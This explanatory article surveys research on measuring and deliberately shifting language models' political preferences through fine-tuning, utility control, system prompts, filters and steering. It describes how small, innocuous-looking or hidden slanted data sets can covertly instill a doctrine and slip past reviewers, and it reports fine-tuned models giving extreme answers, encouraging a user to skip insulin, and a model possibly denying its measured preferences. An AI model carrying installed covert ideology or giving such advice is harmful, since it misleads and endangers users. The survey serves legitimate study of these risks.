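# Editing AI models' preferences to install political or official values

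## How a language model comes to have preferences, and who can change them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask these models about taxes, wars and elections, and the answers can lean towards one political side. Researchers have developed ways to measure and change a model's preferences, mostly to correct values that emerged in training without anyone choosing them. The same methods work for instilling other values, such as those of a party's programme or a state's official doctrine.

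An early experiment used the same method to try to give a model a political lean and to remove one. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 conversational models eleven political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place a person on a political scale, and most of the models scored left of centre on most of them. Rozado then further trained three copies of one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the training service OpenAI sells to its customers. The first copy learned from about 34,000 passages, drawn from left-leaning magazines and authors and from left-leaning answers written by an AI model. The second learned from about 32,000 passages with a right-wing slant, and the third from about 14,000 longer passages based on the work of a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right. When Rozado repeated the tests, the first two copies had moved to the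 left and right respectively, and the third was nearer the centre. All three copies started from the same model and were trained through the same service, with the same number of passes over the data.

Rozado's three collections differed in size and style as well as in politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, matched theirs more closely. They had an AI model answer 200 economics questions in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced way, then trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. On subjects other than economics, the right-leaning set moved the copy's answers 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning set moved them 0.17 to the left, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy trained on the balanced set ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Training a model to be balanced therefore still requires someone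 to decide what counts as balanced.

### Pre-training: the text a model learns from

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. A trained model is made up of these weights, and they contain whatever it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

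During pre-training, a model picks up political opinions from the text it learns from, without anyone adding them deliberately. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave sentence openings to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pre-trained. The model completed "Medicare for All would" as an opponent of the policy might, predicting disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" as an abortion-rights campaigner might. A model at this stage can express many political views, and the prompt affects which one it expresses. Rozado's results suggest the same. Five models that had only been pre-trained scored close to the political centre, about where random answers would put them. But about 42% of their answers were unusable, and Rozado treats that part of the study as inconclusive.

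Developers choose which text to collect for training and which to filter out. A government could demand that they drop banned sources or add official ones. It may also be able to influence the training data without demanding anything, by publishing large amounts of text online. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that collections of text used to train models contain material the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

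An experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much the choice of training text can matter. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes training one copy further on political articles from Wikipedia and another on articles from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. In debates, the original model and the Wikipedia copy shifted more readily toward the views of left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy shifted more readily toward those of right-wing users, especially the radical right.

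### Post-training: how a model learns to answer

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers shape how it answers through post-training, which uses example answers, human or AI ratings, or written principles. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. When Tam gave the post-trained version of Llama the same sentence openings, it no longer wrote like a campaigner. It called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and gave arguments for and against.

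Developers may set a model's politics without noticing when they fine-tune it on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned identical pre-trained models on one of two popular data sets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains machine-generated exercises in following instructions. Neither was made to teach a view on immigration. Yet after training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the run. After training on Alpaca, its neutrality hardly changed, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Training on ratings, which normally comes next, changed little. In the usual rating data, the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values, so the model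 has nothing political to learn from the difference. When Bhatia and colleagues built a data set in which the two answers expressed different values, training on ratings could shift the model's stances too.

Some of the left-leaning bias in language models may come from aims that developers regard as apolitical. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the standard goals of post-training, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If that is right, developers who want a centrist model have to train it specifically to be centrist.

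More people control post-training than pre-training. They include the developer, the contractors who write and rate answers, and any customer who pays for a fine-tuning service. The data sets can be as small as those of Graham and colleagues, most of which had between 50 and 200 examples. Specifying the desired politics takes even less text. *PoliTune* (2024) reproduces the instructions that its researchers gave to an AI model to produce training material for a right-leaning and a left-leaning chatbot, and the openings differ only in the words "Republican" and "Democratic" and the matching labels for the ideology. A government could require approved example answers on listed subjects, or add its doctrine to the written principles. It could also make release conditional on passing a political test and let the developer work out how to pass.

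### System prompts, output filters and copies of the weights

The two remaining places lie outside the weights. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, usually without the user seeing them. The company that runs the service writes it, and that company is often not the one that trained the model. Of all these places, the system prompt is the quickest for a government to get changed, because the company can add a sentence about a disputed territory in minutes and delete it the next day.

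Prompting seems to affect a narrower range of subjects than training does. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers in the system prompt of the unaltered GPT-4.1 as sample responses. On economics, this produced most of the slant that fine-tuning had. On other subjects, the right-leaning samples had little effect, although fine-tuning on the same material had shifted the model on those subjects too.

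An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces its inputs or answers. The model may write a full account of a forbidden event, and the filter deletes it before the user reads it. Filters belong to the service provider, and a government can demand one by supplying a list of words and topics to block, as it has long done with websites.

Many developers, including Meta and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The system prompt and the filter stay on the provider's computers. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that a political restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, while one in the weights is in every copy, including copies in countries where the government that wanted it has no authority. The developer cannot remove it from copies already downloaded.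 The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the selection of training data among the decisions that a developer cannot revise once the weights are public. However, people who download the weights can fine-tune them again, towards or away from the original developer's values.

### What the main terms mean

A model's "preference" here means a pattern in its choices, whether or not the model has any inner experience. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues describe two states of the world, require the model to answer "A" or "B", and repeat the question with the options in reverse order. They count the model as preferring the outcome it picks more often across repetitions. Bhatia and colleagues instead let the model write freely and classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

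These two measures may not agree. Tam points out that a forced choice prevents a model from answering that both sides have a case, so a model may look left-wing on a questionnaire and still write balanced essays. Rozado grants that this concern is valid, but notes that the results lean the same way across models, repetitions and nearly all the tests, which random noise would not produce.

Value installation means deliberately giving a model a political or moral outlook chosen by someone in authority over it. This can be done openly, as when a party puts its own name on its chatbot and so deceives nobody. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, mention political campaigns as a case where a model with a chosen ideology is useful.

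Three more terms describe what users may encounter, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose that in 1987 soldiers in a country called Norland shot striking dockworkers in the port of Vell, and a user asks a chatbot what happened there.

In a refusal, the model openly declines to answer, as in, "I'm not able to discuss the events at Vell. Can I help you with something else?" The user learns nothing about 1987, but knows that the model won't discuss it and can look elsewhere.

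State-aligned framing is a fluent answer that promotes a government's official account without refusing any part of the question: "In 1987 the authorities restored order at Vell after agitators with foreign backing had shut down the port. The calm that followed laid the ground for the city's prosperity." This answer leaves out the people who died, and a reader who has never heard of them has no reason to suspect the omission.

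Ideological capture is the installation of values that serve one party, state or doctrine in a model that its provider presents as a general-purpose tool. For example, a user might ask a chatbot sold as an everyday assistant to compare pension plans before an election, and it might reply, "Start with the Unity Party's plan, the only one that serious economists consider affordable. The others would put your savings at risk." This answer alone doesn't establish capture, because careless training data could have produced it. The term applies only if someone in authority chose the outlook and the provider sells the model as a general-purpose tool. A reader with some knowledge of the subject can recognise refusals and state-aligned framing from the text, but identifying capture also requires knowing who chose the outlook.

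### The dual-use worry

Mazeika and colleagues propose utility control, which means training a model so that its measured utilities (numbers that are higher for outcomes it prefers) match a chosen target. In their demonstration, they took the target preferences from a simulated assembly of American citizens to reduce political bias. But the training step requires only a list of questions with the desired distribution of answers. A ministry of information could supply that list just as easily, and the training would run the same way, so utility control can serve harmful ends as well as harmless ones.

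The worry that governments could impose political values on AI models has a basis in current policy. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires providers of generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, an official list, and to restrict content that, in Liu and colleagues' summary, threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The measures differ greatly in scope and requirements, but each makes a government the judge of some political property of a model.

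Whether this is a serious danger depends on several factual questions. Preference editing might work poorly, wear off, or damage the model so much that nobody would want to use it. States might settle for refusals and filters and leave the weights alone. If they do edit the weights, outsiders might not be able to detect it, because a slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal. It is also unclear how much the published research adds to what a government with its own AI industry could do without it. Graham and colleagues had to take a position on this last question, since their results show how to give a model an ideology using data that passes a provider's safety checks. They released the training data and test questions but withheld the trained models. They judged that the benefit to safety research outweighs the remaining risk of misuse, which they acknowledge.

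## Measuring a model's preferences and rewriting them to a chosen target

A developer has to find out what a model's preferences are before moving them towards a target. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues do both by turning thousands of the model's small choices into a ranking of outcomes, then training the model to reproduce a ranking from another source.

### From forced choices to utilities

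Mazeika and colleagues started with a list of 500 outcomes, each a short description of something that might happen. Some concern the model itself ("You receive a kayak"). Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a national carbon tax in the United States. They had 23 models of very different sizes choose between pairs of outcomes, using the forced choice between A and B described in the previous section.

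They ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They swap the order because many models lean towards one letter when they have no clear favourite. GPT-4o leans towards A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. A model that answers A every time picks each outcome in half of the 20 trials, so the pair counts as a tie.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. A program therefore starts with a random selection of pairs, provisionally estimates the utilities, and then concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on outcomes it has rarely compared. With this method, Mazeika and colleagues need only 8,965 pairs.

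To get from choices to numbers, they use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here μ is the outcome's average utility, and σ² is the variance, which expresses how much the utility fluctuates from one draw to the next. The outcome with the higher draw wins the comparison. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, which gives the probability that the model picks x over y:

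P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ converts a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model picks a carbon tax (x) over a rise in interest rates (y) in nine of ten trials with the options in one order and five of ten in the other, or 70% overall. The fitting program looks for averages and variances that predict this share and the shares for all the other pairs as closely as possible. Suppose it finds μx = 0.8 and σx = 0.6 for the tax, and μy = 0.3 and σy = 0.8 for the interest rates. The square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, close to the observed 0.70.

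Suppose a third outcome, a government shutdown (z), has μz = −0.7 and σz = 0.6. Even if nobody has asked the model to choose between the tax and the shutdown, the formula predicts that it will pick the tax with a probability of Φ(1.5/0.85), about 0.96. Checking such predictions against the model's actual choices tests whether the utilities describe its preferences. If the model preferred the tax to the rate rise, the rate rise to the shutdown and the shutdown to the tax, no three averages could reproduce its choices.

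Mazeika and colleagues set aside a random sample of pairs and test whether the fitted utilities predict which outcome the model picks more often. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a program that answers at random.

### What the utilities showed

More capable models had more coherent preferences. The fitted utilities were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with a correlation of about 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping pre-training data.

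They also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass along as it processes text. The classifiers could hardly predict the utilities of the smallest Llama model in the study, but for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

Coherence in this sense depends only on how preferences are ordered, so a committed communist and a committed libertarian could both score 100%. To find out where the models stood politically, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for US policy, on subjects such as health care, education and immigration, and measured each model's utilities for them. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions while simulating more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these sets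 of utilities differed most. A single direction accounted for 74% of the variation and separated the left from the right. Most of the AI models sat close together on the resulting map, which they consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers.

The map shows politicians as one model, Llama, simulates them from data that ends in December 2023, so it can't show more about American politics than Llama had learned. The simulations look broadly plausible. The simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump.

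In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility that models assigned to saving different numbers of people from each country. They fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people. They then calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries by finding where two curves reach the same utility. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, although it may deny this when asked directly.

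### Utility control: replacing the ranking

To correct values like these, Mazeika and colleagues take their target from the simulated citizens' assembly mentioned earlier. In a real assembly, randomly selected members of the public deliberate on contested questions. Here, Llama 3.3 70B plays the citizens.

For each question, a program draws six profiles from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile lists a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The program then randomly assigns each person to be a Democrat or a Republican, with equal probability. Llama receives the profile in its system prompt, with an instruction to keep to that person's biases and beliefs.

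Llama's prompt also includes instructions not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. These instructions are asymmetric because they keep the Democrats away from their party's edge but the Republicans away from the centre. The designers' wording could therefore affect the target's politics, even though the procedure is meant to be representative.

Each simulated citizen votes for A or B, and the share of votes for each option becomes its target probability. If four of the six choose A, the target for A is 4/6, about 0.67. The procedure has no round of discussion, although deliberation is the main point of a real assembly.

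The next step is fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to minimise this quantity, averaged over all the training questions:

loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

Here p is the target probability for A, and P(A) is the model's probability of answering "A". The loss is lowest when the two are equal. With a target of 0.67, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.84, using natural logarithms. The loss falls to about 0.64 when the probability is 0.67. The model thus learns to match the assembly's split instead of always choosing the majority's answer.

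Training a model on single letters could damage its other abilities. To prevent this, a second term in the loss penalises any difference, at each layer, between the model's activations and those of the original model as they process ordinary instructions and answers. Mazeika and colleagues also don't change the final part of the model, which converts activations into words.

The data set contained 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, with 10,196 used for training and 2,550 for testing. On the test questions, the original model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time, and the retrained model 90.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The share of answers that named the model's own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, and they regard this tendency as mostly preserved. On the political map, the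 retrained model moved away from the cluster of other models. They describe its political bias as visibly reduced, but give no score for the bias before or after retraining.

Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly put familiar outcomes into new pairs, which is easier than ranking unfamiliar ones. The score of 90.6% shows that the model had learned the assembly's ranking, but the test didn't measure what the model would write in an essay about one of the policies. Mazeika and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

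It is also doubtful whether a model can stand in for the public. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. With a simple prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as the answers of people from different countries were from each other. A prompt tuned on half the questions reduced this to about twice as far. The citizen profiles are more detailed than a nationality, but the result is a reason to check simulated votes against real ones.

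### The same procedure with party officials

Suppose the governing party of Norland, the invented country from the previous section, wants a model that shares its views. It can keep the questions, the training program and the test, and only has to replace the census profiles with profiles of party officials. This table shows invented votes on a question in which option A is "Newspapers may publish without a licence" and option B is "The government licenses newspapers to protect public order".

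| Step | Citizen assembly | Party officials |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A or B, as above | The same |
| Source of the votes | Six census profiles | Six profiles of officials |
| Votes for A | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Target probability for A | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Loss to minimise | −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B) | The same |
| Protection of other abilities | Penalty for changed activations | The same |
| Test | Agreement with the majority on unused questions | The same |

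In the Thurstonian model, a target of 0.67 puts free publication 0.43 standard deviations above licensing, and a target of 0.17 puts it 0.97 below. A model that had already learned the citizens' answer would start with a loss of about 0.98 on this question. Training would reduce the loss to about 0.45 by lowering the probability of A to 0.17.

Real officials would have to vote 76,476 times to cast six votes on each of 12,746 questions, so the party would probably simulate them too. It could also skip the vote and write the targets itself. A target of 0 for A trains the model to choose licensing every time. The doubts about simulated citizens matter less in that case, because a party that knows its own doctrine doesn't need a model to predict what people think.

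The published result doesn't guarantee that the party would succeed. The original Llama's answers already matched the assembly's on nearly three-quarters of the questions, and a doctrine further from the model's starting point would require more change. But Rozado's left-leaning and right-leaning copies of GPT-3.5 suggest that fine-tuning can shift a model's political leaning in either direction.

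### Are the measured preferences real?

The forced choice is the most disputed part of the measurement. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of lives from 11 countries with GPT-4o, using two answer scales. The first had four points and no midpoint, so the model had to favour one country. On that scale, GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally, much as it had for Mazeika and his co-authors. The second scale added a midpoint meaning "No preference". GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings largely result from how the question is put, and that treating them as properties of the model is risky.

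Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can also reveal indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. On this reading, answering A in both orders indicates indifference, and averaging the two results records a tie. Averaging also made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models, which supports this interpretation.

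For human lives, however, the two signs of indifference conflict. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries in the way it was between $3,000 and the car, its forced choices should have averaged out to a flat ranking, and they didn't. Yet it declared itself neutral whenever it could. These results can both be correct, because a model may break ties in a consistent way that shows only when it can't call the options equal. Tam's point that a forced choice can hide a balanced view matters more for a chatbot that writes essays than for a model that must shortlist one of two applicants.

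Other format changes also had large effects. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions, or had the model reply with a number instead of the full text of an option. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Asking the models to give reasons first when they compared job applicants' cover letters also changed some of their preferences considerably.

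Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability in their own checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded them, relabeled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, stayed highly correlated across these variations. The checks show that the rankings aren't just noise, but they don't address the objection about neutrality, because none of the variations lets the model decline to choose.

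Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that the outcomes are pieces of news, whose value depends on what the model already believes. A model that thinks cancer has been cured may assign low utility to news of a cure. The same could happen with a policy that a model believes is already law, so comparisons between models are less exact.

Later work has confirmed that models' preferences are coherent but cast doubt on what this means for behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, across four kinds of outcome: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and none of the 28 fits fell below 88%.

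Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has anything like desires.

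This finding weighs more against fears of an AI pursuing its own goals than against the worry about installed politics, because a chatbot can favour a party by giving slanted advice, without trying harder on tasks that help it. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences did match their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

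Preferences can also fail to carry over from simple questions to decisions in which several aims conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas and measured the weight each one gave to its own gain, other players' gains, equality and the environment. They used 15 established tests from economics, then made separate estimates from play in three games about shared resources and common risks. The tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. So the models seem to have some stable tendencies that the standard tests can miss. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) surveys earlier research, including several studies that found a similar gap between models' stated values and their choices.

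One response is to measure preferences from decisions that resemble real use. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model to estimate the probabilities of various possibilities and make a decision. They then calculate how much weight the model must have given to different mistakes for its decision to make sense. In a political audit, the auditor could ask the model to divide a budget or rank applications. Rewriting only the model's A-or-B answers might leave such decisions largely unchanged, and an auditor who tested only those answers wouldn't notice.

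### What other editing methods take as input

Utility control takes numbers as input, so its user can specify how strongly the model should prefer one outcome to another. Other methods take other kinds of input, and the Norland party could express its doctrine on newspapers in any of these forms.

Preference optimisation would use pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one marked. One answer might defend licensing and the other criticise it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses such judgements to train a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the scoring model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way, the model learns from whole answers instead of single letters, so the training also affects tone and argument. The answers in each pair have to express different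 values, since Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary rating data hardly changes a model's political stances.

Written principles require much less material and save the party the work of deciding thousands of cases. The party could write, "Explain that licensing protects public order", and a model would use the sentence to judge or revise draft answers, which then serve as training data. But the model would have to interpret the principle in situations the party didn't foresee.

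With synthetic documents, the developer trains the model on a large collection of machine-written articles, textbook pages or reports that treat the desired view as ordinary fact. This training works the same way as pre-training. The documents needn't contain questions or model answers, so a reviewer who looked only for approved replies to political questions would miss them.

To steer a model's internal activations, a developer starts with two contrasting sets of text, such as arguments for and against licensing. The developer records the model's activations on both sets, calculates the average difference, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running. This doesn't change the weights, so the operator can strengthen the effect or switch it off at any time. Mazeika and colleagues suggest methods of this kind as a way to improve utility control, but they used only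 fine-tuning in their own demonstration.

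## Training a model to take a political side, and how well it holds

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests soon after its release, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. He then built a right-leaning chatbot to show how cheaply it could be done. He started from GPT Davinci, a model closely related to ChatGPT that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune, and chose in advance the views it should express: conservative positions on family and religion, support for free markets and military intervention abroad, and acceptance of some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism.

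For the training material, Rozado selected 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers by hand, then used another OpenAI model to produce more by rewording them. *The Crazy Years*, an online discussion that quotes Rozado's account, gives the final total as 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that he had kept out of the training data. The computing for trial runs, training and testing cost less than $300.

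Rozado later trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on much more text, 7.6 million and 6.8 million tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of one). *How Chatbots became Political* puts the cost of training the two at about $2,000. OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens for this kind of training, according to *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 5b2*. At that price, two passes over both collections would cost about $230, so most of the money probably went on trial runs and generating part of the text.

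### How few examples are enough

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested how much slanted data it takes to shift a model's political leaning. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including race, immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They told GPT-4 not to mention the political side, so that the answers would look neutral at a glance. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on about 1,000 answers on a single subject, all from one side.

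GPT-4 labelled each new answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and each model's score was the average of its labels. Before training, both models leaned left on most subjects. After right-leaning training, some scores rose by nearly 2, the full width of the scale. GPT-3.5 moved further than the smaller Llama model. Because the answers are under 100 words each, training the GPT-3.5 version would have cost only a few dollars at OpenAI's price.

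Much less data also worked. When Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its scores on the economy and on race came close to −1. Training it on 100 right-leaning answers moved both scores well to the right. The model also shifted substantially when they mixed 1,000 slanted answers into the 52,000 exercises of Alpaca, the instruction data set described earlier. A reviewer who read 100 random examples from that mixture would find about two slanted ones, and neither would name a party.

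These scores probably overstate what an ordinary user would notice. The test prompt told the models to give an answer that reflects a distinct political ideology and to state their position clearly. The same models might hedge if a user simply asked about immigration. However, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on the Political Compass, a public questionnaire.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that only two to three dozen question-and-answer pairs can shift a model's political alignment. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes how the PoliTune researchers gave Llama and Mistral models a political viewpoint with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments to a model instead of reworking all of it.

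### Views on subjects outside the training data

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the slant spread to subjects that the training answers didn't cover. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also became strongly right-leaning on science. The researchers had removed any training question that touched on a second subject, so the model hadn't seen answers about science in that training.

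The effect of training on Graham and colleagues' economics answers spread to other subjects in the same way, and so did the effect of material that hardly looks political. One data set has 62 practical questions about business and finance, such as how to set prices or forecast revenue. Training on the answers shifted GPT-4.1 by 0.14 to the right or 0.13 to the left on subjects outside economics, depending on their slant. These shifts were about three-quarters as large as those from the openly argumentative economics answers. Training on another data set, 50 pieces of workplace advice that explain individual complaints in structural terms, shifted the model by 0.15 to the left.

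Training a model to favour certain music can also shift its political answers. Graham and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational questions about songs and artists, one to favour country music and the other to favour pop, indie and hip-hop. The country copy's answers on politics and society moved to the right and the other copy's moved to the left, although the training data mentioned no party, politician or policy.

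Because an AI model scored these answers, Graham and colleagues repeated the scoring with models from three other companies, and the results correlated at 0.98 or higher. A version in which the models only picked A or B showed the same pattern. On an outside set of opinion questions with no AI judge, the shifts were small but in the expected directions. A partisan score of 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, also moved less than GPT-4.1, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

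A similar experiment with sports teams produced no such split. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The two copies mostly gave similar answers to nine political questions chosen in advance, with no clear lean either way, though both occasionally gave radical answers. The sports data was very simple, and the music answers may have contained more clues about the kind of person who would give them.

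Graham and colleagues favour the explanation that a model uses such clues to learn to write like a particular sort of person, then carries that character into other subjects. The right-leaning economics copy, for example, went along with claims about race and intelligence when the question sounded academic, but it resisted conspiracy theories. A copy trained to praise classical music like a snobbish professor gave right-leaning answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment. The cause is still uncertain, and some of the effect may be shallow. When asked to choose physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the right-trained copies picked "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than the original model did, and the left-trained copies picked them less often.

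| Experiment | Starting model | Training examples | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, RightWingGPT | GPT Davinci | 578 answers, reworded into 5,282 pairs | Right of centre on tests not used in training |
| Rozado, left and right copies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34,434 and 31,848 passages | Moved left and right on political tests |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B | About 1,000 answers on one subject | Up to nearly 2 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
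| Graham and colleagues, economics | GPT-4.1 | 200 answers | 0.19 right or 0.17 left on other subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Graham and colleagues, workplace advice | GPT-4.1 | 50 answers | 0.15 left on other subjects |
| *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* | Qwen2.5-32B | Simple statements of team preference | No clear lean left or right |

This spread makes political training efficient but hard to control. If the governing party of Norland trained a model only on its doctrine about newspapers, the model might adopt the party's line on trade unions without further work. But it might also pick up views on medicine or religion that the party doesn't hold.

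### Extreme answers and bad advice

Some unplanned changes are worse than a shift in opinion. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to probe for far-right views and 85 for far-left ones, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 on the far-right prompts and 0.11 on the far-left ones. The left-leaning economics copy scored 0.37 on the far-left prompts. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, it wrote that "nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains." The country-music copy scored 0.65 on the far-right prompts.

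Many of these prompts invite an extreme answer, so the scores don't show how often a user would get one by accident. The scores also don't always follow the direction of the training. The right-leaning economics copy scored 0.28 on the far-right prompts and 0.31 on the far-left ones, which looks more like a general loss of restraint than a move to the right.

Training had a similar effect on health advice. Graham and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 50 pieces of marketing text for food supplements, all of whose claims were backed by research. They then tested how it responded to users who described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as giving up a necessary treatment. On a scale where 1 means a firm correction, the original model scored 0.74 and the marketing copy 0.59. Another copy, trained on false claims about food safety, scored 0.10. It encouraged a user who was skipping insulin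 and claimed that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes.

All but one of the copies still scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The exception, which was trained on false food-safety claims, lost 16 points. A developer who checked only a model's abilities would therefore miss most of these changes.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code and found that the models then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Graham and colleagues build on this work, but most of their training material was accurate, unlike Betley's faulty code, and all of it passed OpenAI's safety screening.

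### Do the model's actions change?

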